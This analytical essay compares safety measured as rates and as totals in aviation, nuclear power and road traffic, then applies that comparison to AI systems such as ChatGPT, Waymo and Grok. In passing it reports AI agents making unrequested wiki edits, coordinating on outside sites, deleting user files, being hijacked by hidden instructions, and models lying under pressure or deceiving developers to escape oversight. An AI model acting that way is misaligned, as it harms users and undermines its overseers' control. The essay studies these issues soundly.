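President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security after a Trans World Airlines jet exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. According to the commission's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), US airlines had 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. The rate had fallen steeply between 1950 and 1970 but had then stayed flat for two decades.

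The commission warned that the number of accidents would grow with traffic unless the accident rate fell. It cited a Boeing projection that, at the existing rate, an airliner would crash almost every week worldwide by 2015. It therefore asked government and industry to cut the rate of fatal accidents by a factor of five within ten years. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007), the transport secretary, Federico Peña, had earlier declared a goal of zero accidents, but the commission thought an 80 per cent cut more realistic. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in 2000 that a second commission, ordered by Congress, had recommended the same cut.

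The commission chose a cut in the accident rate large enough to outweigh the expected growth in air travel. The Federal Aviation Administration forecast more than 800 million passengers in 2007, up from just over 500 million. If flights grew in the same proportion, accidents would rise by about 60 per cent at a constant rate, but fall by about 68 per cent if the rate were cut five-fold.

Defense Daily's *Fatal U.S. Airline Accident Rate Plunges* counts 16 fatal accidents and 800 deaths in the starting period, fiscal years 1994 to 1996. The two commissions' reports led to a joint team of airlines, manufacturers and officials, which looked for the most common causes of fatal crashes and chose remedies. In June 2006 the FAA believed that the country was on pace to meet the goal of an 80 per cent cut, which many had scoffed at, according to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%*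 (2006). By October 2007 the fatal accident rate had fallen by 65 per cent, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. That missed the goal, but a fall of that size would reduce the number of accidents by 44 per cent even with 60 per cent more flights.

The joint team's next goal was to halve the risk of death on US commercial flights between 2010 and 2025. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one person. Worldwide, there were fewer than twenty fatal airliner crashes in 2015, far fewer than the almost weekly crashes in Boeing's projection.

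Technology and training would probably have improved without a numerical goal, so the commission can't take all the credit. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* also criticises the programme for concentrating on the lessons of past accidents and neglecting problems that would emerge as air traffic grew. The January 2025 crash that ended the long run of safety fits this criticism. An airliner and an army helicopter collided in crowded airspace near Washington, killing 67 people, and investigators found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in the previous three years or so.

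### Reactor-years and the size of the fleet

Nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. They license plants individually, and a plant endangers people nearby for as long as it holds radioactive fuel, regardless of how much electricity it sells. Koessler and colleagues report that the United Kingdom considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

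Other limits apply to core damage, which happens when nuclear fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. It doesn't always release much radioactivity, because a strong building surrounds the reactor. A common limit is one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one accident a century on average, and 5,000 equally safe reactors would have one every two years.

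In 1979, soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that the same risk per reactor would produce more accidents as the number of reactors grew. In *Nuclear Energy*, he supposed that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of releasing significant radioactivity. A hundred reactors would then have one such accident every 200 years on average, but the 10,000 needed to make nuclear power the world's main source of energy would have one every two years.

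Weinberg didn't think public confidence could survive even modest contamination that often, because "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere." He took the parallel with air travel from Lundberg, whom he misnamed Lindstrom. He thought aviation had survived because flying became safer per mile and people grew somewhat used to occasional crashes, and that nuclear power would need both changes too.

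The accident rate was very uncertain. The figure of 1 in 20,000 came from a 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen, who thought it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the true rate were ten times higher, 10,000 reactors would have five accidents a year. Before Three Mile Island, Weinberg had been reassured by about 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown, including those of the US nuclear navy. But even if the true rate had been 1 in 2,000, there would have been a 47 per cent chance of no meltdowns in that time.

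Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a badly wrong estimate of their safety soon becomes clear from the accident record. The world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years in total. *The Aviation Paradox*, which contrasts the two industries, argues that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown and that reactors are probably less reliable than official assessments predict. If so, a limit on meltdown risk per reactor-year mostly constrains a calculated probability rather than an observed accident rate.

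In *The Second Nuclear Era*, Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984) tied the acceptable rate of core melts per reactor to the number of reactors. They accepted the US regulator's proposed goal of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years for the roughly 500 reactors expected by 2000, which implied one core melt every 20 years worldwide. They judged the same goal "almost surely insufficient" for a fleet several times larger, or even ten times larger. With 5,000 reactors, keeping to one core melt every 20 years would require a rate of one per 100,000 reactor-years.

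Weinberg and colleagues thought that engineers could make reactors much safer at a bearable cost. The design for Sizewell B, a reactor planned in England, had extra pumps and generators and a second containment vessel. These and other measures added about 20 per cent to the capital cost, and the calculated probability of a core melt was about a hundredth of that for a typical US reactor. Weinberg and colleagues also wanted the government to develop reactors whose safety came from basic physics rather than from equipment and operators that could fail.

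Regulators tightened the limit somewhat for new plants. International nuclear safety advisers recommended at most one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years for these, while keeping 1 in 10,000 for existing ones. But the huge fleet was never built, and the world has about 440 power reactors today. It has had three major core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is not surprising, since an accident rate at the older limit would produce about two in 20,000 reactor-years. Counting each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately brings the number to five, and several early reactors also had partial meltdowns.

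Each national regulator was responsible for its own country's plants, and nobody had the authority to limit the world's total. Public opinion helped limit it. In the United States, companies cancelled 58 reactors between 1978 and 1983. But they had stopped ordering new ones in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, and Weinberg and colleagues also blame high costs and weak demand for electricity.

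In *New Life for Nuclear Power*, a 2003 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Weinberg imagined as many as 4,000 reactors replacing fossil fuels. He still thought people could manage the risks, though he conceded that another serious accident was possible. At the old limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of that size would average one core-damage accident every two and a half years.

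### Deaths per mile and deaths on the road

Cars have no equivalent of aviation's limit per flight-hour. The US government sets standards for vehicles and roads, and uses deaths per mile to judge progress. This rate measures the safety of driving separately from the amount of driving, which few politicians have wanted to restrict.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) records 36 deaths in 100 million miles of driving in 1900. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Over those 125 years, the death rate per mile fell by 97 per cent, while the number of deaths rose about a thousandfold.

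Most of the rise in deaths came before 1966, when Congress passed two major road safety laws. In official figures since then, the death rate per mile has fallen and mileage has risen, with opposite effects on total deaths, but both changes have been slower.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven, billions | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50,900 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 1,260 | 4.33 |
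| 1979 | 51,100 | 1,529 | 3.34 |
| 1992 | 39,300 | 2,247 | 1.75 |
| 2000 | 41,900 | 2,747 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,700 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,200 | 3,130 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,600 | 3,330 | 1.10 |

In US road traffic, the years from 1966 to 1979 are the clearest case of the death rate falling without a fall in total deaths. *Highway Safety 1979*, a government report, credits federal safety programmes with a 39 per cent fall in deaths per mile driven since 1966. But Americans were also driving 64 per cent more, so about as many people died in 1979 as in 1966 (0.61 × 1.64 ≈ 1).

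Without the safer cars and roads, though, the same amount of driving would have killed about 84,000 people in 1979. The lower death rate reflected a real improvement in safety, but the increase in driving offset it.

Between 1992 and 2000, US road deaths per mile fell by 13 per cent while total deaths rose by 7 per cent, according to NHTSA data published by Hampden-Sydney College. From 1966 to 2025, deaths per mile fell by 80 per cent, but total deaths fell by only 28 per cent. The Gore commission wanted the same 80 per cent cut in the accident rate in aviation within ten years.

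The government published both total deaths and the death rate per mile every year, but it often chose the rate as its target. In 2003 the transport department aimed to cut the rate from about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles to 1.0 by 2008, but the 2008 rate was about 1.26. The rate rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then began a long decline. The first quarter of 2026 was the sixteenth in a row with fewer deaths than a year earlier, even though people drove more, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

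### Vision Zero

In October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, which set a long-term target of zero for the total number of deaths and serious injuries in road traffic. The policy makes the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for ensuring that ordinary human mistakes don't kill people. Sweden put cable barriers between opposing lanes, lowered many speed limits and installed speed cameras.

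A target of zero deaths per mile is the same as a target of zero deaths, but interim targets differ depending on whether they limit the rate or the total. Sweden set interim targets of at most 270 road deaths in 2007, 220 in 2020 and 133 in 2030, regardless of how much traffic grows.

About 540 people died on Swedish roads in 1997. Sweden badly missed its first target for road deaths, with 471 in 2007. It met its second target in 2020, with 204 deaths, when the pandemic had reduced traffic. Sweden had recorded 221 deaths in 2019, so the pandemic probably made little difference to whether it met the target.

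Vision Zero is a goal rather than a cap like those in climate policy, because governments don't close the roads once deaths reach a yearly limit. Its effect depends on what governments do to meet it. Los Angeles adopted the goal in 2015 and aimed to end road deaths by 2025, but its yearly deaths rose from fewer than 200 to more than 300. The US Department of Transportation made zero deaths its long-term goal in 2022 but set no date.

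### What passengers and operators can use

Someone boarding a plane cares about the chance that this flight will crash and little about how many other flights there are that day. Lundberg and Weinberg both accepted this, and Weinberg observed that if the accident rate stayed constant, flying would have been no riskier for a passenger in 2000 than in 1960.

An airline also has more control over its own accident rate than over the industry's total number of accidents. It controls its training and maintenance, but not how much its rivals fly. If it wins passengers from an equally safe rival, its own accidents will tend to rise while the industry's total stays the same. If it attracts people who would otherwise have driven, total deaths across air and road travel may fall. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks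 of September 2001 because they drove instead of flying. A strict cap on aviation deaths could also increase road deaths by making flights scarce.

These are good reasons to judge an airline by its accident rate, but a government can't use them to decide what the rate should be. The Gore commission started from the number of crashes that traffic growth would bring and worked back to a cut in the rate, which airlines and manufacturers could then pursue. This method works only if someone repeats the calculation as traffic grows.

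The passenger's point of view also leaves out people who never chose the activity. If traffic doubles and pedestrian deaths per mile driven stay the same, a pedestrian's risk doubles. Weinberg's plan for 4,000 reactors would have put up to ten on each site. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, people living near the largest sites would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident there, even though every reactor met its limit. For hazards like these, some regulators limit the risk from a whole site, or divide a national limit among installations.

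## Incident rates for AI systems

Calculating risk per use for an AI system requires counting both the harms and the uses. Aviation regulators can do this because crashes are hard to miss and airlines log their flights. AI companies know how much people use their products but rarely find out what happened after a conversation ended, and outsiders often don't know the number of uses or the number of harms.

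### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, when the estimates were published, so the Australian Psychological Society puts the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares hadn't changed, that would mean about 1.35 million and 630,000 people.

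These figures measure distress among users, and most of those people might have been in crisis without ChatGPT. In US surveys, about 5 per cent of adults say that they seriously considered suicide in the past year. A chatbot can help such a person by suggesting a crisis line, or do harm by encouraging the idea. To get from distress to harm, one would need two more numbers:

expected harms = conversations with people in crisis × share that get a poor response × chance that a poor response leads to serious harm

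OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut poor responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, but it did not publish how common they were before or after the update. It also gave no estimate of how often a poor response leads to harm, which would be very hard to find out.

Test results can't reliably fill the gap. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide, and applying the 9 per cent failure rate to 1.2 million people gives 108,000. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who graded responses also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

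With the rate of poor responses cut by 65 per cent, their total would return to its old level only if conversations with people in crisis became 2.9 times as common (1 / 0.35). Weekly users grew by about an eighth between October and February. If nothing else changed, the total fell by about 60 per cent despite this growth.

The estimates of distress are uncertain because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detection software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce 800,000 cases a week, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Human readers can't check all the flagged cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

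The choice of denominator also affects how large the problem looks. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05 per cent of messages, which looks smaller than 0.15 per cent of users. But ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, and 0.05 per cent of that is about 9 million.

Measuring the model's replies also misses failures elsewhere in the product, such as the one Chakarian (2026) covers in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

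### Crashes per million driverless miles

Driverless taxis have the best-measured incident rate of any AI system. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

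| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The comparison needs careful adjustment. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of their injury rate. It also leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

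An incident rate can nearly double depending on what is counted. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

The data come from Waymo, but they rest on crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and anyone can download them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in this comparison gets much snow, so the rates don't show how the cars would perform in a snowy winter like Minneapolis's.

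### Why Waymo prefers rates to counts

Waymo argues that people should judge it by crashes per mile because a growing fleet has more crashes even if it drives more safely. By its own figures, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles through December 2025 with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 121 crashes. By June 2026 the total had risen by about 60, to about 182, while the overall rate had fallen to 0.67. The June figures also add Atlanta, which accounts for a few of the additional crashes. Human drivers would have had about 360 injury crashes over the added distance.

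A city that capped Waymo's injury crashes at their 2025 level could easily make its streets more dangerous. Some passengers who couldn't get a driverless taxi would take one with a human driver, whose injury crash rate is 5.6 times as high.

Whether the fleet reduces total crashes depends on how much human driving it replaces. Waymo's cars have 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so crashes fall as long as every 100 driverless miles replace more than 18 human ones. Crashes would increase only if more than about 80 per cent of Waymo's miles were new travel. Waymo says that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent, but that doesn't follow from its rates, because a small fleet's new miles could exceed that share of its own travel while adding very little to a city's traffic.

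Like an airline, a developer has more control over its incident rate than over its incident count. OpenAI can train its model to respond better to suicidal people, but it can't decide how many of them open the app. If two chatbots give equally good answers, the one with 900 million users will appear in a hundred times as many negative news stories as the one with 9 million, so the count wouldn't help someone choose between them.

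### xAI's limits on answers and lies

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has gone further than most companies in setting numerical limits on what a model does per request. In the policy it published in December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

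Both conditions limit the failure rate in tests, which is only one part of risk per use. An answer rate of 1 in 20 gives little protection against a persistent user. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a user who tries 14 wordings of a question will more likely than not get an answer. After 59 attempts, the chance is 95 per cent. The limit is also the same for a weak model and an expert-level model, although an answer from the expert-level model could do far more damage.

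*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limits, calls them "near-meaningless". It also objects to how xAI applied them to a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had argued that the model's MASK results weren't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but the limit made no such exception. A model can lie nearly half the time and stay within the limit, so meeting it does seem to show little about safety.

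The current policy, which took effect on 30 June 2026, includes neither number. xAI (2026) instead promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk and to proceed only if the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety. Limiting probability and severity is better than limiting answers on a test. But xAI doesn't set a number for either, so outsiders can no longer check whether a model meets the standard.

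xAI still measures rates. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat, and with 1 or 2 per cent when users tried to trick it. On a test of harmful tasks for agents, it complied with 30 per cent. Instructions hidden in an agent's working material hijacked it 33 per cent of the time. A single average for all use of Grok would depend mostly on how many people were chatting and how many were running agents.

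Although xAI publishes limits and test results, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives it and two other companies failing grades and ranks it seventh, down from fourth.

### Counts without a denominator

Public records of AI incidents mostly contain counts. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a volunteer-supported archive of news reports and other submissions. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, from 100 million to 300 million. Incidents per user may therefore have fallen, or they may have risen if journalists stopped reporting the kinds of chatbot mistakes that had been news a year earlier.

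The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. What counts as a single entry varies enormously. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), combines reports from several software developers who lost data. Another, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), describes a company reorganisation, which was included because it could plausibly make future harm more likely.

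By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had also published descriptions of 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Nobody can tell whether 19 is a lot without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out or how many hours they ran.

It isn't clear what should count as one incident. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents to more websites than the company had first disclosed. The agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, leaving links to help one another with tasks. They exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some to coordinate work on a problem about cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested a single page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times. One could count this as one incident, several, or tens of thousands.

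Incident counts also depend on what developers disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that METR found by having an AI agent search public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models are very unlikely to cause seven-eighths of the world's agent incidents. Their share is high because Anthropic publishes unusually detailed reports, and a developer that published nothing would have contributed no incidents.

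### What the law requires companies to report

Laws on AI incidents require reports of individual events, usually serious ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophe as the law defines it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must give the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies.

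New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment.

None of the three requires developers to report how much people used the system, so regulators can't calculate a rate from the reports alone. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users, and OpenAI does so for ChatGPT's search feature. But that law doesn't connect these figures to incidents under the AI Act.

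The same gap exists for milder harms and for driverless cars. Starting in July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users they had. US federal rules require Waymo to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and California's regulators collect mileage from robotaxi companies.

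Many agent incidents may not qualify for a report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover the episodes involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was then developing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, but Johnston would prefer that the laws be expanded.

### Dilution

Requiring usage figures would let regulators calculate incident rates, but a rate can fall while total harm rises, even if the product is no safer. For example, if a chatbot causes 100 harms in 10 million uses one year and 200 in 100 million the next, the rate falls fivefold while the number of harms doubles.

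Imagine that all the harm comes from bad answers to medical questions, and that most of the new users want help with emails.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 1 million | 2 million |
| Other uses | 9 million | 98 million |
| Harms | 100 | 200 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 2 |
| Harms per million medical questions | 100 | 100 |

Someone who asks a medical question faces the same risk in both years. The company could deliberately lower its average by giving away a harmless feature, much as fuel companies can meet a carbon intensity standard by selling more of the cleaner fuel.

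According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often over time and for a broader range of tasks. The share of messages with signs of suicidal thinking could therefore fall while the number of such messages rises. The share of users who send such messages is less affected by this growth in use, because a person who sends more messages about spreadsheets still counts once.

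The remedy is to divide by uses of the same kind, as in the last row of the table. OpenAI's 65 per cent cut is an example, because it concerns poor responses within conversations about suicide. Waymo similarly compares its cars with human drivers in the same neighbourhoods. The rate is then a fairer measure of safety, although the total still doubles in the example from the table.

### Rarity

A company may also report that a failure has never happened. How much this proves depends on the number of chances the failure had to happen. If each use has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. A true rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record if it would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time, and this happens when:

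e<sup>−np</sup> < 0.05, so np > 3 (more exactly, 2.996)

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Suppose a company tests its model on 10,000 dangerous requests and gets no dangerous answers. At that confidence level, the test shows only that the model answers fewer than about 3 in 10,000. If users make a million such requests a week, the result is consistent with almost 300 dangerous answers a week. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

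The rule requires a lot of data even for common activities. A fleet of driverless cars would need to drive 3 / 0.000000011 miles, or about 273 million, without a death to show that it is safer than the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation in 2016 and got 275 million.

Waymo has now driven almost that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars, including some that other drivers caused, and any deaths increase the distance required. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, which makes it a poor comparison for city taxis. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes where it operates, so it combines them with serious-injury crashes. Its cars have had about three crashes in this combined category, against 58 expected from human drivers,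 which is already a clear difference.

A company can't rely on experience alone to estimate its risk of catastrophe. Under the rule, it would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 1,000. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and each new model starts with almost no record. Waymo deals with this by pooling the miles from all its software versions, which assumes that the versions are reasonably alike. That assumption is easier to defend for a car that does the same job each year than for a chatbot that has recently become an agent.

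### Shared failure

The rule of three assumes that uses are independent, but uses of the same AI model aren't. Unlike a thousand human drivers, a thousand robotaxis all run the same software, so a situation that causes an error in one may cause it in all of them.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped at intersections (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Tow trucks spent hours removing them, and the mayor said some had blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

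Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the company's statement that they successfully handled 7,000 dark lights during the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to proceed, and Smart Cities Dive reports that these requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond. A procedure that worked well when one car needed confirmation failed when hundreds needed it at once. The number of crashes per million miles couldn't have revealed this risk in advance, and it doesn't include harms such as a delayed ambulance.

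When systems fail for the same reason, the average incident rate doesn't change, but the worst days are much worse. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in the road on any day. If the cars fail independently, about one stops each day, and ten or more stop on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they all fail for the same reason, no cars stop on most days, but all 1,000 stop together about once every three years. Both cases average one stop per 1,000 car-days, but a city can tow one car a day, while 1,000 cars stopped at once could block its fire engines.

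Language models have the same weakness. Once someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and posts it online, anyone can use it on any copy of the model. An incident rate measured the day before would then be far too low.

Shared failure also weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose a company's 10,000 test requests are 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, and results for rewordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, which leaves the equivalent of 198 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.5 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

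One advantage of identical copies is that a developer can correct them all at once, which no one can do for a city's human drivers. Within days of the power cut, Waymo announced a software update to help its whole fleet cope with widespread outages.

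## Risk per unit of capability

A rate per use counts a question about a recipe and a week of unsupervised programming as one use each. Dividing by capability is a way to allow for how much the system can do:

risk per unit of capability = expected harm over a period / capability of the system

A target for risk per unit of capability works like a carbon intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of GDP. It allows total risk to rise as long as capability rises at least as fast. But unlike GDP, capability has no standard unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether the ratio rises or falls.

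### Four possible denominators

Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, is the easiest proxy for capability to count. But compute is an input, so dividing risk by it rewards waste. A developer that used twice as much compute to train an identical model would halve its reported risk per operation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. A fixed limit on risk per operation would have let total risk grow just as fast.

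A benchmark index combines many test scores into one number. Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model describes the company's own version, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of tests. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, on a single scale, much as exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers.

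The result depends on the choice of tests, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars. Using the index, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the period.

Task length is a more intuitive measure. METR gives AI agents tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a task length of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Most of these tasks involve software, so the measure is a poor guide to a model's ability to help in other fields, such as biology.

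Economic value is the closest of the four to what people want from AI, but the obvious way to measure it, revenue, depends on prices. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models cost less than the ones they replaced. If a company cuts its prices by a fifth and sells the same amount, its risk per dollar of revenue rises by a quarter, even though its customers get what they got before. The full value to users would be a better denominator, but it is much harder to estimate, partly because many people use AI for free.

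### How the scale settles the answer

Suppose the longest task that AI models can finish grows from 4 minutes to 12 hours, which are roughly METR's estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, and the best models of early 2026. This is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings. Suppose total risk triples over the same period.

If the length of tasks a model can complete grows 180-fold while expected deaths or losses triple, risk per hour of task length falls 60-fold. The developer could announce a 98 per cent improvement even though total risk had tripled. If it had promised only to keep the ratio from rising, it could have let total risk grow 180-fold.

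Doublings of task length are also a reasonable unit, as an alternative to hours. Task length has grown roughly exponentially, so researchers usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space. Counting doublings requires choosing a starting point.

| Unit of capability | Old model | New model | Risk per unit, if total risk triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of task length | 0.067 | 12 | Falls 60-fold |
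| Doublings above one minute | 2.0 | 9.5 | Falls by 37% |
| Doublings above one second | 7.9 | 15.4 | Rises by 54% |
| Doublings above one hour | −3.9 | 3.6 | Meaningless, because the old model's capability is negative |

Every row describes the same two models and the same tripling of risk.

Counting doublings is a problem because the scale has no natural zero. Celsius has the same problem. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50.

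Whoever designs a benchmark index likewise chooses where zero lies and how big a point is. Suppose an older model scores 130, and a newer one scores 150 and carries 25 per cent more risk. The newer model's risk per point is then 8 per cent higher. Subtracting 100 from every score would preserve the order of the models and the gaps between them, but the newer model's risk per point would then be 25 per cent lower than the older model's. Dividing by perplexity, a measure of text prediction that OpenAI has suggested as a yardstick for limits, would favour the worse model, because worse models have higher perplexity.

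A natural zero isn't enough either. Task length in hours has one, but so does the square root of task length, and both rank models in the same order. If capability is hours raised to the power k, it grows by a factor of 180<sup>k</sup> in the example, and the ratio falls only when:

180<sup>k</sup> > 3, so k > log 3 / log 180 ≈ 0.21

Risk per unit falls 4.5-fold with the square root (k = 0.5) but rises by 78 per cent with the tenth root (k = 0.1). To defend using plain hours (k = 1), a developer would have to argue that going from 11 hours to 12 is worth as much as going from zero to one. Capability tests cannot settle this because it is a claim about benefits.

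Some comparisons avoid the problem. In the example, total risk triples whatever scale is used for capability. If two models are equally capable, the one with less total risk also has less risk per unit of capability. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in July 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies, so it rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Opus 5, as it had for Fable 5.

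### The case for accepting more risk with more capability

The best argument for the ratio is that a fixed cap ignores the benefits of capability. Imagine a medical model that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 10. A cap of 5 deaths a year would forbid it, and 990 more people would die each year as a result. A limit of one death caused per 50 prevented would allow it, but would still rule out a model that caused 10 deaths to prevent 100.

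This argument supports dividing risk by benefit, though, and capability is an imperfect proxy for benefit. Mythos Preview, for example, is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, which helps people who defend computer systems but would also help people who attack them. A higher score on a hacking test raises measured capability, but it may raise risk more.

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed risk against benefit directly. In the simplest version of the model, society decides how many years, T, to use a powerful AI technology before stopping. With Jones's illustrative numbers, consumption grows by 10 per cent for each year of use, and each year carries a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies:

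consumption after T years = c₀ × e<sup>0.10T</sup>

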